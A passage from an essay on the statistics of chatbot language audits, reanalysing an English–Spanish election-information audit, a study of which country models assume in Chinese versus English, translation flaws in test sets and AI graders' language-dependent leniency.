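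Missing sources may help explain the gap on ordinary questions too. When an answer to an ordinary question cited nothing, it was complete only a third of the time, and less than a tenth of the time in Spanish. ISD thinks the model had probably not searched the web in these cases. If models search less often for Spanish questions, they will rely more on what they learned in training, which is often out of date and short on local detail. De la Fuente offers another explanation in a summary of press coverage by ISD (2026), that fewer sources exist in Spanish. The audit offers some evidence against that, because models that cited sources for ordinary questions used a similar mix in both languages. ISD recorded whether five of the models searched, so its data could show how much of the gap remains when a model searched in both languages.

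### When a report's own figures disagree

ISD's report gives inconsistent values for some figures. It puts the gap on ordinary questions at 16 points in several places but 14 in one, the gap in refutation at both 2 points and 1, and DeepSeek's English score at both 63 and 64 percent. Readers can check some of these figures against others in the report.

The gaps for the six models average slightly more than 16 points, so 16 is almost certainly right and 14 is an error or a leftover from an earlier draft. DeepSeek's average across both languages is 51.3 percent in an appendix, which fits 63 percent in English and 40 percent in Spanish, whereas 64 and 40 would average 52. The two refutation figures may both be correct. If the models refuted 272 of 300 claims in English and 268 in Spanish, the rates would round to 91 and 89 percent, but the difference would be 1.3 points, which rounds to 1.

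None of these discrepancies changes the conclusions below.

### Gaps by model

All six models did worse in Spanish. The confidence intervals in the table were calculated from ISD's published percentages, not by ISD itself, on the assumption that the answers are independent. For Gemini, ISD reports only that the score fell by more than 20 points, so its interval is based on a fall of 21.

| Model | English | Spanish | Language gap | 95% interval, in points |
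|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% | 23 points | 12 to 34 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | 40% | 23 points | 12 to 34 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84% | under 64% | over 20 points | 11 to 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64% | 50% | 14 points | 3 to 25 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66% | 56% | 10 points | −1 to 21 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89% | 82% | 7 points | −1 to 15 |
| All six | 71% | 55% | 16 points | 12 to 20 |

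The overall gap of 16 points, give or take about 4, is far too large to be luck. GPT-5.5's gap is not statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.07. These results could easily be misreported as showing that four or five chatbots serve Spanish speakers worse and that GPT-5.5 does not.

The data do not support that statement. GPT-5.5 gave faulty answers to 16 of the 150 ordinary questions in English and 27 in Spanish. The confidence interval for this gap includes zero, but it also includes 15 points, or 150 more bad answers per thousand in Spanish. The audit was too small to establish whether a single model has a gap. If GPT-5.5's true gap is 7 points, an audit with 150 answers per language would find a significant difference less than half the time. OpenAI also could not claim to have shown equal service within a margin of 5 points, because the 90 percent interval used for that test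 runs from about 1 to 14 points. Comparing the answers question by question might give a clearer result. For example, if GPT-5.5 failed nine questions in both languages, its gap would be significant, with a p-value of about 0.04.

In the audit, GPT-5.5 gave Spanish speakers better answers than the other five models did. Its Spanish score was about the same as Gemini's English score and higher than the English scores of the other four. A Spanish-speaking voter choosing among these chatbots has good reason to prefer it, whatever the exact size of its language gap.

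It is less clear that GPT-5.5 has a smaller gap than the others. DeepSeek's gap is statistically significant and GPT-5.5's is not, but as Gelman and Stern warned, that does not show that the two gaps differ. An omnibus test of whether the gap varies across the six models gives a p-value of about 0.08. GPT-5.5 looks like the most even-handed of the six when the gap is measured in percentage points, but it had few faulty answers in English and so had less room for a large increase. It looks slightly worse than average in relative terms, because its share of faulty answers rose by about 70 percent from English to Spanish, compared with about 55 percent for all six models together.

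### Gaps by state and by question

Minnesota had the widest gap of the ten states, with a score of 77 percent in English and 50 percent in Spanish. Pennsylvania had the best English score, at 82 percent, but fell to 57 percent in Spanish. ISD found no strong link between a state's share of Spanish speakers and the completeness of the answers.

Even if the true gap were the same in all ten states, the measured gaps would differ by chance, and one state would have the largest. Each state has only 90 ordinary answers per language, so its gap has a standard error of about 7 points. If the true gap were 16 points in every state, the largest measured gap would average about 27 points, which is what ISD found in Minnesota. Minnesota's officials still have reason to worry about a gap that size in answers to their voters, but these results are not good evidence that their state is worse than the other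 nine.

ISD singles out one question, whether a voter can vote by mail. Only 42 percent of the Spanish answers were accurate and complete, 35 points below the English ones. Muse Spark gave a complete answer in Spanish only for Arizona, and DeepSeek only for Colorado and Michigan. ISD asked this question for all ten states, which gave 60 answers per language, and the interval for the gap runs from about 19 to 51 points. Part of the gap may come from how ISD wrote the questions, because two of the ten English versions asked for more than the Spanish ones did.

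### Testing the difference between two gaps

ISD concludes that the language gap depends on the context, because it was wide on ordinary questions and almost absent on misleading ones. That conclusion needs a direct test of the interaction between language and question type.

The gap is 16 points on ordinary questions and 2 points on misleading ones, so the interaction is 14 points. The first gap has a standard error of 2.24 points and the second one of 2.45. Random errors in the two gaps do not cancel out when the auditor subtracts them. If the answers are independent, the standard error of the difference is

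√(2.24² + 2.45²) ≈ 3.3 points.

The interaction is therefore more than four times its standard error, with a 95 percent interval from about 7 to 21 points. ISD's alternative figures, a gap of 14 points on ordinary questions and 1 on misleading ones, would lead to the same conclusion.

This calculation assumes that the answers are independent, but the six models answered the same questions and sometimes failed on the same ones. When asked about mistakes on Pennsylvania mail ballots, for example, all six gave an outdated answer in at least one language. In the most extreme case, the six models would always receive the same grade, and the audit would have only 150 independent answers to ordinary questions and 50 to misleading ones per language. The overall gap on ordinary questions would still be clear, with an interval from about 5 to 27 points, but the interaction would no longer be significant,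 with a p-value of about 0.09. The models' scores differ too much for the extreme case to be true, but the evidence for the interaction is weaker than the first calculation suggests.

The gap's dependence on question type is also weaker when measured with odds ratios. The odds of a faulty answer to an ordinary question are about twice as high in Spanish as in English, and the odds of failing to refute a false claim are about 25 percent higher. The difference between those two increases has a p-value of about 0.1. An auditor who ran a logistic regression on ISD's data might therefore report no significant interaction between language and question type, while one who compared percentages would report a very strong one.

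A more basic problem is that the two gaps measure different things. An ordinary answer passes only if it is accurate and complete, while an answer to a misleading question counts as a refutation if it clearly rejects the false claim, even if it says little else. Since Spanish answers mostly fail by leaving things out, a measure that requires completeness will show a wider gap on any kind of question.

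ISD's figures allow a rough comparison on similar standards. For ordinary questions, an answer graded "incomplete" still gets the main point right. If those answers count as passes, 88 percent of English answers and 82 percent of Spanish ones pass. For misleading questions, requiring an answer to direct the user to an official source is stricter than requiring it to refute the claim.

| Standard | Ordinary questions | Misleading questions | Difference between the gaps |
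|---|---|---|---|
| Main point right | 88% and 82%, a gap of 6 points | 91% and 89%, a gap of 2 points | 4 points |
| Useful detail included | 71% and 55%, a gap of 16 points | 81% and 69%, a gap of 12 points | 4 points |

With either standard, the interaction falls from 14 points to 4, which could easily be due to chance. The second row is only an approximation, because linking to an official source is not the same as giving a complete answer. Even so, most of the contrast ISD reports seems to come from how much the graders required of each answer. In Spanish, the models stated the main point nearly as well as in English, whatever the type of question, but were noticeably worse at supplying the details.

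A voter who asks whether a machine can flip her vote mainly needs to hear that there is no evidence of it. Missing details do more harm to a voter who asks what identification to bring, because she needs the full list. ISD's result also may not extend to false claims that have received less attention than the ones it tested. The models were best at rejecting claims about past election fraud that journalists had examined at length, and only Grok gave a refutation when asked about illegal ballot collection in North Carolina.

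Combining both kinds of question into one score would hide how much the language gap depends on the kind of question. Three-quarters of ISD's questions were ordinary, so a pooled score would be 76 percent in English and 63.5 percent in Spanish, a gap of 12.5 points. With equal numbers of ordinary and misleading questions, the gap would be 9 points, and with three misleading questions for every ordinary one, it would be 5.5. A company could therefore more than halve its reported gap by changing only the mix of questions.

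### Which limits could create the gap

ISD's report lists several limits of its method. Some add noise that could obscure a real gap. The more serious ones could produce a gap even if the chatbots served both languages equally well.

Asking each question only once adds noise in both languages, but the noise largely averages out across the 900 answers in each language. The confidence intervals already account for it. The noise matters most for small groups of answers, such as the 15 that each model gave in Spanish about each state's ordinary rules.

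ISD chose states with recent changes in the law, lawsuits or past controversies, where chatbots were most likely to make mistakes. It asked about the same states in both languages, so this choice cannot create a gap where none exists, but it may affect its size. In 2025, for example, a court ruled that Pennsylvania could not reject a mail ballot only because the voter left off the date or wrote the wrong one. If Spanish pages take longer to reflect such rulings, the gap will be wider in these states than in states whose rules have not changed. The 16-point gap is therefore an estimate for ten difficult states and may not apply to the whole country.

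For five of the six models, ISD used developer interfaces instead of the chatbots that voters use. This distorts the language gap only if the products treat one language better or worse than the models do. They might, because companies add election features that a developer interface does not show. In 2024, Anthropic told Dugdale and colleagues that it had adjusted its systems so that questions in Spanish would better trigger a pop-up directing voters to TurboVote, a voter information service. Voters may be better served than ISD's results suggest if such a feature works in both languages, but the real gap is wider if it works only in English. ISD tested the public version of Meta's chatbot by hand and found a gap of 23 points, so the developer interfaces are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

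The wording of the questions could have created part of the gap. In ISD's appendices, seven of the 150 ordinary questions include a follow-up in English that is missing in Spanish. For example, only the English version of Minnesota's registration question asks for the deadline, and only the English version of Michigan's voter identification question asks which forms officials accept. A Spanish answer may therefore leave out the deadline because the question didn't ask for it. Two more Spanish questions, one for Utah and one for Ohio, do not name the state, although ISD did give the models a location. These nine questions could add at most 6 points to the 16-point gap, if every model answered them completely in English and none did in Spanish. At least 10 points must therefore have another cause.

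Uneven grading is the limitation that ISD's checks do least to rule out. The side-by-side review covered only the 25 questions with the largest differences between languages. This was a good way to catch serious mistakes, such as an analyst marking a correct Spanish answer as false. But analysts may also have been slightly stricter in Spanish, marking a borderline answer "incomplete" when they would have passed it in English. The review was poorly suited to catching this, because it changes the grade by only one step and the question might never have been reviewed. Such small differences could matter, since most of the reported gap consists of answers that got the main point right but lost the top grade for what they left out.

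Unfair grading would explain the remaining 10 points only if the analysts had wrongly marked down about one in ten Spanish answers. That seems a lot for people working from prepared answers, but the disputed Chinese grades in Jin and colleagues' health audit show that errors on this scale can happen, at least with an AI grader. ISD could check by having analysts regrade randomly chosen pairs of English and Spanish answers, including pairs that received the same grade, without seeing the original grades.

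## Legal and administrative questions: when language changes the country assumed

ISD told the models which state each voter lived in, so the same rules applied to the English question and the Spanish one. But people often don't say where they live, and a correct answer about unemployment insurance in Boston is wrong in Berlin or Beijing. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested what models do when a question names no country. The models often described China's rules and hardly ever American ones when asked in Chinese, but they seldom described China's when asked in English.

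### Sixty questions that name no country

Wang and Suresh wrote 60 short prompts in English and Mandarin Chinese, such as "Tax filing and payment procedures" and "Minimum wage setting mechanisms". They removed the names of countries, laws and agencies, and a bilingual researcher checked that the two versions of each prompt meant the same thing.

The researchers sent the prompts to four American models (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three Chinese ones (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B) under three conditions. The first had no system prompt. In the second, the system prompt told the model to be a helpful assistant and answer directly and concisely. In the third, it told the model to give only its single best answer. This produced 60 × 2 × 7 × 3, or 2,520, answers.

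One bilingual annotator read every answer and recorded which country's rules it used. An answer counted as American if it named the United States or mentioned something specific to it, such as the Internal Revenue Service. Other labels covered China, any other single country or region, answers that compared several countries, general answers that fitted no particular country, and refusals. A second person coded 150 of the answers and agreed with the first on 125, with a kappa of 0.78. Neither knew which model had written an answer, but both could see its language. Their expectations may therefore have influenced some labels, but they probably don't explain differences this large.

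The table combines all seven models, using counts worked out from the published percentages. Each row describes 420 answers.

| System prompt | Language | US | China | Another country | Several countries | No particular country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | English | 24% | 4% | 1% | 46% | 25% |
| None added | Chinese | 1% | 51% | 0% | 12% | 35% |
| Helpful | English | 25% | 1% | 1% | 28% | 45% |
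| Helpful | Chinese | 1% | 45% | 0% | 10% | 44% |
| Only one answer | English | 75% | 1% | 16% | 0% | 8% |
| Only one answer | Chinese | 2% | 53% | 1% | 0% | 43% |

With no added system prompt, the models settled on one country in 52 percent of Chinese answers but 28 percent of English ones. The helpful prompt changed little, except that English answers compared countries less often and were general more often.

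Demanding a single answer raised the share of answers about one country to 91 percent in English but only to 57 percent in Chinese. Wang and Suresh combine the two languages, reporting a rise from 37 to 76 percent for the American models and from 44 to 72 percent for the Chinese ones. These averages don't show that nearly all of the increase came from English. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models became less likely to describe China, dropping from 62 to 46 percent.

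A model's country of origin does not explain the pattern. Across the three conditions, DeepSeek described China's rules in 48 percent of its Chinese answers and 7 percent of its English ones. Gemini described American rules in 54 percent of its English answers and less than 1 percent of its Chinese ones.

Wang and Suresh suggest that Chinese text about institutions mostly concerns mainland China, so models learn to connect the language with that place, but they stress that their audit cannot identify the cause. The prompts may also contain clues to the country that survived the editing. The Chinese versions use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, and one uses *xingzheng fuyi*, the name of a procedure under China's Administrative Reconsideration Law. The English versions use the American spelling "labor". Repeating the audit with traditional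 characters and British spelling would show how much these clues matter.

### When a different answer is a fault

Nobody marked these answers right or wrong, so they do not show a language gap in the usual sense. Different answers in English and Chinese would fail a strict parity standard, but a suitability standard might require them.

*Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) argues that some answers should change with the language. For example, a model that gives "911" as the emergency number in every language would give most of the world the wrong number. The paper tests, in six languages, four methods of making a model treat languages more alike. All four raised the model's average score on academic questions, by up to 2.3 points, but lowered its score on questions about everyday life in particular countries, by up to 3.4 points. Companies that try to close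 language gaps may therefore remove local knowledge that users want.

That second result depends on what counts as correct. Han and colleagues removed the country from each question and expected the model to infer it from the language, with Spanish implying Spain. By that standard, the correct answer to a Spanish speaker who asks for the emergency number is 112, even if the speaker is in Mexico or Arizona, where the number is 911.

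Wang and Suresh take the opposite view for legal and administrative questions. Immigrants, foreign students and their families often write in the language they find easiest, which may not be the language of the country whose rules apply to them. A fluent answer may then rest on the wrong country's rules, which Wang and Suresh call "institutional-framework misselection risk". English speakers face this risk too, and the paper cites a report that Canadian accountants were correcting AI advice based on American tax law.

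Suppose 90 of every 100 people who ask a chatbot about tax, wages or pensions in Chinese live in China. If the chatbot always assumes China, those 90 will get the right country's rules, which is better than giving everyone a vague answer. But the other ten will get the wrong rules every time, and those who are new to a country may be the least able to notice. The 90 percent is a guess, and the real share varies by product. OpenAI and Anthropic do not officially offer their chatbots in mainland China, so a larger share of their Chinese-language users probably live elsewhere.

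The two views conflict less once the auditor considers what information the chatbot has and how much harm a mistake would do. If a user says that she works in Boston, the chatbot should give her the same unemployment insurance rules in every language, and any difference is a fault. If she gives no location, her language is some evidence of where she lives. Guessing her country from it does little harm when she asks about holiday food, but a wrong guess about a tax deadline could lead to a fine, and the mistake is worse if the answer does not mention the guess.

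Wang and Suresh's labels do not distinguish answers that name the country they assume from answers that leave it unstated. An answer that begins "In China" gets the same label as one that cites a Chinese agency without naming the country, although a reader in Boston would spot the problem much sooner in the first. The audit therefore measures how often models assume a country, but not how often they mislead readers.

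### Asking the user or stating the assumption

Wang and Suresh recommend that a chatbot ask where the user is when the answer depends on it. If it has to answer first, it should begin by stating which country it has assumed, or briefly compare a few countries. They did not test either remedy. In two of their three system prompts, they told the models to answer directly, which discourages questions, and they had no label for responses that asked for the user's country.

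Other evidence suggests that chatbots ask too few questions. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026), lawyers specialising in immigration, foreclosure and personal injury reviewed legal advice from chatbots and found that they did not ask for facts needed to judge a claim or defence, and often missed the person's basic problem.

Knowing the country is not enough to answer many of these questions. Unemployment insurance in the United States varies by state, and a migrant's entitlement can depend on her visa. Each follow-up question the chatbot asks makes it more tiresome to use, and Wang and Suresh note that this burden may fall hardest on newcomers who do not know the official terms. Privacy is also a concern, because the lawyers warned that legal confidentiality may not protect what people tell a chatbot. This matters much more for immigration status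 than for the name of a country.

Stating which country an answer assumes takes one short sentence and doesn't make the user answer a question first, so it seems a sensible minimum for every answer that depends on local rules. It works only if the user knows that rules differ between countries and tries again. When a mistake would be serious, it is better for the chatbot to ask for the country first. A product could also use the location of the user's device, though that would indicate the wrong country for someone in Boston asking about her mother's pension in Shanghai.

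A chatbot may apply the wrong law even when it has been told which country the question is about. *CrossLex* (2026), a set of test questions on the law of China, California and Germany, includes wrong answer options based on this mistake, which it calls jurisdiction confusion. An auditor should therefore send two versions of each question, one that names the country and one that does not. The first tests whether the chatbot gives the rules correctly in both languages, and the second tests which country it assumes.

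### Dependence between answers

A standard test of whether language and assumed country are related gives a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻²⁶⁸ for all 2,520 answers. The test treats every answer as independent but, as in ISD's audit, the models all answered the same questions. There are only 60 questions, with 42 answers to each, and if a question's Chinese wording points strongly to China, it will probably do so for all seven models.

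Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, illustrate the problem with a test of two cat food recipes. A company serves each recipe once a day for 28 days, using seven cats for four days each, and weighs how much they eat. The 56 measurements seem to favour one recipe. But a cat with unusual tastes affects the results on all four of its days, so the company has learned less about cats in general than it would have from 56 independent measurements.

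A formula gives a rough idea of how much evidence remains. Wang and Suresh have 1,260 pairs of answers, each made up of an English and a Chinese answer to the same question from the same model under the same condition. There are 21 pairs per question. If the differences within pairs on the same question have a correlation of *r*, the 1,260 pairs are worth about as much as

1,260 / (1 + 20*r*)

independent pairs. With no correlation, that is all 1,260. With a correlation of 0.3 it is 180, and with perfect correlation it is 60, one for each question. The answers also share models, which this formula ignores.

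Wang and Suresh recognise the problem. They call the pooled test descriptive and base their conclusions on other checks.

The simplest check is to count models instead of answers. In all seven models, under all three conditions, answers about China were more common in Chinese and answers about the United States were more common in English. If language made no difference and each model were equally likely to lean either way, the chance of all seven leaning the same way would be 2/2⁷, or about 0.016. This is the smallest p-value possible for a test that counts only the direction in which each of the seven models leans.

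The second check is a cluster bootstrap. It repeatedly draws models and questions at random from the originals, allowing repeats, keeps all their answers, and recalculates the difference between languages. The spread of the results shows how much the difference depends on which models and questions were in the audit. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes a similar method that draws whole questions with all their answers.

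Wang and Suresh did this 5,000 times. For the American models with no added system prompt, answers about China were 42.5 percentage points more common in Chinese than in English, with a 95 percent interval from 17 to 65 points. Treating the answers as independent would give an interval from about 36 to 49, roughly a quarter as wide. All 12 of the study's intervals of this kind lie above zero, though the lowest starts at 5.6 points. With only three or four models in each group, these intervals are rough and tend to be too narrow.

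Wang and Suresh also removed one model or one group of topics at a time, and the difference between languages never fell below 12.5 points. They then looked only at answers that chose one country, in case the pattern came from general answers being more common in one language. In every group of models and every condition, at least 63 percent of the English answers in this subset chose the United States and at least 87 percent of the Chinese ones chose China. The size and consistency of the pattern, which the pooled p-value does not measure, show that it is real for these seven models.

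### One gap per question

Most language audits look for smaller differences, where dependence among answers can change the conclusion. Suppose an audit of English and Spanish has 60 questions, with 21 answers to each question in each language, and 85 percent of the English answers and 75 percent of the Spanish answers are correct. Treating the 2,520 answers as independent gives a standard error of 1.6 points for the 10-point gap and a 95 percent interval from about 7 to 13 points.

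The simplest remedy is to calculate one gap per question and analyse those gaps. If the models answered a question correctly 18 times out of 21 in English and 12 times out of 21 in Spanish, its gap is 29 points. Doing this for every question gives 60 gaps, and the auditor then works with these 60 numbers, however many answers lie behind them. If they average 10 points and have a standard deviation of 30, the standard error is

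30 / √60 ≈ 3.9 points.

The interval now runs from about 2 to 18 points, with a p-value of about 0.01. The gap is still significant, but the auditor knows its size much less precisely than the first calculation implied. If the average gap had been 5 points, the first method would have given a p-value of about 0.003 and the second about 0.2.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the same approach for comparing two models on one set of questions, and gives an example of how much dependence between questions can matter. The example uses 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, for a total of 2,500 questions. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points for a model's average score. Accounting for the dependence between the ten versions of each problem raised it to 1.62.

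Analysing by question can also give a narrower interval than a calculation that ignores the pairing of prompts. This can happen when the 60 questions differ greatly in difficulty but have similar gaps.

This method accounts for the choice of questions but not of chatbots, so its result applies only to the chatbots in the audit. An auditor who wants to generalise to others should also calculate the gap for each chatbot and check that the result holds across them. Mixed-effects regression can account for both choices at once.

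### Why test questions are a sample

The idea that results should hold across questions as well as across people comes from psychology, where Herbert Clark argued for it in 1973 in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. Researchers at the time treated the people in their experiments as a sample of all people, but treated the words they tested as the only words that existed.

If an experiment finds that people recognise 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs, the reason may be that a few of the nouns are easy words. Testing another thousand people will not correct for this, because they will find the same nouns easy. The researcher will become surer of the difference between these two sets of words but learn almost nothing more about nouns and verbs in general. To support the general claim, the difference has to be large compared with the variation from word to word.

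Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) add that experiments on language can hardly avoid sampling, since there are too many possible sentences to test them all. Ignoring this can produce false findings. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976), Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with no real effect to find. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for variation among people alone, or among words alone, raised false alarms at least ten times as often as intended, so a test meant to do so 5 percent of the time would do so at least half the time.

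In a chatbot audit, the questions correspond to Clark's words, and the models and repeated runs correspond to the people. A list of questions can be complete, as when an election office wants to know only how a chatbot handles the 30 questions on its own website. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guide, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

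Most audits make claims of the second kind. A headline about how chatbots treat Spanish-speaking voters, for example, covers far more questions than the audit asked. But even a correct standard error accounts only for chance in sampling the questions, and few auditors sample them at random. Wang and Suresh chose their topics by hand and say that their prompts do not represent what people actually ask.

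Running each question more times cannot make up for having too few questions, and Nguyen and colleagues used only three. Miller gives an example in which each answer is right or wrong and the chance of a right answer is spread evenly across questions from 0 to 100%. Asking each question an unlimited number of times instead of once would reduce the variance of the average score by two-thirds, and so would tripling the number of questions.

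The same limit applies to statistical power. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* shows that when every participant responds to the same items, adding participants raises power only to a ceiling, which may be low. Suppose the true language gap averages 10 points but varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 25. With 15 questions, an audit has at most about a 30 percent chance of finding a significant gap, however many times it repeats the questions. With 60 questions, the ceiling is about 86 percent.

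Repeating an audit to confirm its results raises the same issue. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends that researchers use new test items as well as new participants, and often more items than the original study. Sending Wang and Suresh's 60 prompts to next year's models would show whether the models had changed. An auditor would have to write new prompts to learn whether chatbots also guess the country from the language on other legal topics.

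## Translated questions and AI graders: when the test itself changes with the language

Calculating one gap per question only makes sense if the English and Spanish versions are the same question, marked to the same standard. Translators sometimes change a question's meaning, and AI graders can be more lenient in one language than in another. Either fault can create or hide a language gap without any change in the chatbot.

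### Questions that get harder in translation

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) measured how often individual questions change in this way. They gave 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages to 102 open-weight models, and 400 general-knowledge questions in seven languages to 103 models. Both sets are translations from English.

Their method, item response theory, comes from educational testing and places test takers and questions on a single scale. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the test taker's ability, *a*, minus the question's difficulty, *b*:

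chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + *e*ᵇ⁻ᵃ)

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a problem has a 50 percent chance of solving it. The chance is 73 percent if the model's ability is one point above the difficulty and 27 percent if it is one point below.

When models do worse on everything in Swahili, that is an ordinary language gap. A question shows differential item functioning when it is harder or easier in one language by more than this general gap explains. Organisers of international school tests such as PISA look for such questions and remove them.

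The general difference is hard to isolate because the formula uses only the gap between ability and difficulty. If every model solves fewer problems in Swahili, the models may be weaker in Swahili or the whole test may be harder in Swahili, and the scores would be the same either way. Test makers therefore compare each question with anchors, which are questions they assume have changed only by the general difference.

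Dhar and colleagues estimated the difficulty of each mathematics problem separately in each language and ranked the problems from easiest to hardest. They used the 63 problems whose ranks varied least across languages as anchors. They took the change in the anchors' difficulty from English to another language as the general difference in difficulty between the two languages. They then subtracted this difference from the change in difficulty of each of the other 187 problems and tested whether the remainder was larger than chance would produce, correcting for the number of tests.

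Suppose the anchors are on average 0.60 points harder in Swahili than in English, and another problem is 1.74 points harder. That problem has shifted by 1.14 points beyond the general difference. A model that would have had a 50 percent chance of solving it, allowing for the general difference, now has a chance of 1 / (1 + *e*¹·¹⁴), or about 24 percent. A model that would have had a 90 percent chance now has 74 percent. Dhar and colleagues found that shifts in mathematics averaged 1.14 points in size, counting shifts in both directions. If a problem became easier by that amount, a 50 percent chance would rise to 76 percent.

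On average across languages, 48 percent of the mathematics problems and 32 percent of the general-knowledge questions shifted significantly relative to English. In mathematics, the rate ranged from 34 percent in the least affected language to 63 percent in Swahili and Telugu. In general knowledge, it was 21 percent in Spanish and 69 percent in Swahili.

These shifts can cancel out in the average score, because some questions get harder and others easier, but they make the average less certain. Across both sets, the typical shift was about 22 percentage points for a model with a 50% chance of answering correctly. If the shifts follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 28 points, and an audit with 60 such questions would have a standard error of at least 3.6 points, no matter how many times it repeated them.

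The rates of 48 and 32 percent call for some caution. The models all had fewer than 20 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the largest commercial models have far more. If a stronger model had a 99 percent chance of solving a problem, a shift of 1.14 would only lower it to 97 percent. The anchors came from the same data as the results, and choosing the steadiest problems as anchors left the less steady ones to test. If none of the anchors shifted, the mathematics rate would be 36 percent of all 250 problems. The method also can't detect clumsy translation that makes every Swahili problem harder by the same amount, because the anchors would shift with the rest and the lower scores would look like a weakness in the models.

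### Bad translation or weak model

A shift shows that two versions of a question behave differently, but not why. The best evidence on the cause comes from the same mathematics problems, the widely used MGSM set. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025), Peter, Vilar and colleagues at Google began with results that appeared to show a clear failure by the models. GPT-5 solved 97.6 percent of the problems in English and 80.0 percent in French.

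Some of the translations were wrong. The German version of a question about how many girls were not in the scouts left out the "not", and an orange that cost "5 less" than a watermelon was mistranslated as costing "5 times less". The marking was also faulty. The program that extracted the final number from each answer handled numbers as if they used English punctuation, so it misread French answers that used a dot to separate thousands. It also could not read Bengali numerals properly. The researchers corrected the questions and the program, then tested the same models again.

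| Model and language | Gap with English before | Gap with English after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, French | 17.6 points | 1.2 points |
| GPT-5, Swahili | 2.4 points | 1.2 points |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 53.2 points | 8.8 points |
| Gemma 3 12B, French | 15.2 points | 4.0 points |
| Gemma 3 12B, Swahili | 13.2 points | 12.0 points |

GPT-5's French gap came almost entirely from the test. Better extraction raised its French score by 10 points, and correcting the questions raised it by another 8.4. Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model, also lost most of its French gap but kept nearly all of its Swahili gap, which suggests a real weakness in Swahili. The models that Dhar and colleagues tested are closer in size to Gemma than to GPT-5, so their shifts probably come from both bad questions and real weaknesses, though we can't tell from the study in what proportion.

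The corrected scores may overstate how well the strongest models perform. When most strong models failed a translated problem, Peter and colleagues had Google's Gemini translate it again, and kept retranslating or rewording it until models could solve it. This removes mistranslations, but it could also remove correct Telugu sentences that the models found hard. The improvement from better extraction doesn't have this problem, because extraction doesn't change the questions.

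An auditor can check a shifted question by giving it to native speakers who have not seen the English version or the results. If they also get it wrong, or say that nobody would phrase it that way, the question is flawed. If they find it natural and answer it easily, the models have a real weakness, and the question should stay in the audit. Removing every shifted question would discard some of the best evidence of unequal service.

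### Translating, writing or adapting questions

Auditors can avoid some of these problems by preparing the questions differently, but every method gives something up.

| Method | What it controls | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Translate English questions | The topic and the answer required | Natural wording, and topics the English authors did not think of |
| Write questions separately in each language | Natural wording and relevance to local users | Equal difficulty, so the questions may cause the gap |
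| Adapt questions with native speakers | The task, with mostly natural wording | An exact match, because the adapters have to use judgement |

Translation works well for questions that have the same answer for everyone, such as a registration deadline. However, a set of questions translated from English will leave out where to find a Spanish ballot if no English speaker needed to know. Spanish-speaking voters writing their own questions would probably include it. But their questions might also be harder than the English ones, in which case a lower score would be weak evidence that the chatbot handles Spanish worse than English.

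Adaptation is usually the best compromise for practical advice. The auditor decides what a complete answer must contain, and native speakers decide how someone would ask for it. Sometimes the English has to change too. Peter and colleagues reworded 22 of the 250 English problems, mostly because they were ambiguous. One asked how long a man would take to peel and cut his potatoes but didn't specify whether the answer should be in minutes or seconds. Finally, the auditor should compare the versions to check that neither asks for more than the other, since ISD's Spanish election questions had lost several follow-ups.

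Another option is to write half the questions in English and half in Spanish, then translate each half into the other language. If Spanish scores are lower only on the questions translated from English, the translation is the likely cause. If they are lower on both halves, the chatbot probably serves Spanish speakers worse.

Translated scientific questions need checking, as cultural ones do. In Dhar and colleagues' study, 45 percent of the general-knowledge questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics shifted in difficulty between languages, compared with 24 percent in the humanities. But the order of difficulty was more consistent across languages in science and medicine than in other subjects, which seems to support translating scientific questions and using native authors only for cultural ones. Both results can hold if the scientific questions range from very easy to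 very hard, because a question's difficulty can then change a lot without much effect on its rank.

### Graders that are more generous in some languages

Even when the questions are sound, the grading can go wrong. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), Zhou, Resck and colleagues gave eight AI graders the same content in 23 languages. The content came from *M-RewardBench*, a collection of questions, each with a better and a worse answer, in translations that people had checked. Four graders were general language models that scored answers from 1 to 5. The other four were reward models, which developers use to score a model's answers during training.

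All eight graders scored some languages higher than others. The general models gave the same answers an average of 3.71 in Hindi and 3.25 in English. The reward models tended to give higher scores in languages with less web text, and English had the lowest average. The researchers then accepted every answer that scored above the grader's median for that type of task, using the same cut-off for all languages. For the reward models, acceptance rates differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points.

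The same graders were good at choosing the better answer in a pair. The paper reports accuracy above 90 percent, which many individual results reached, but each grader's average across languages was between 80 and 91 percent. One reward model, Skywork-LLaMA-8B, ranked safety answers correctly 93 percent of the time in English and 87 percent in Ukrainian, but it accepted 23 percent of answers in English and 67 percent in Ukrainian.

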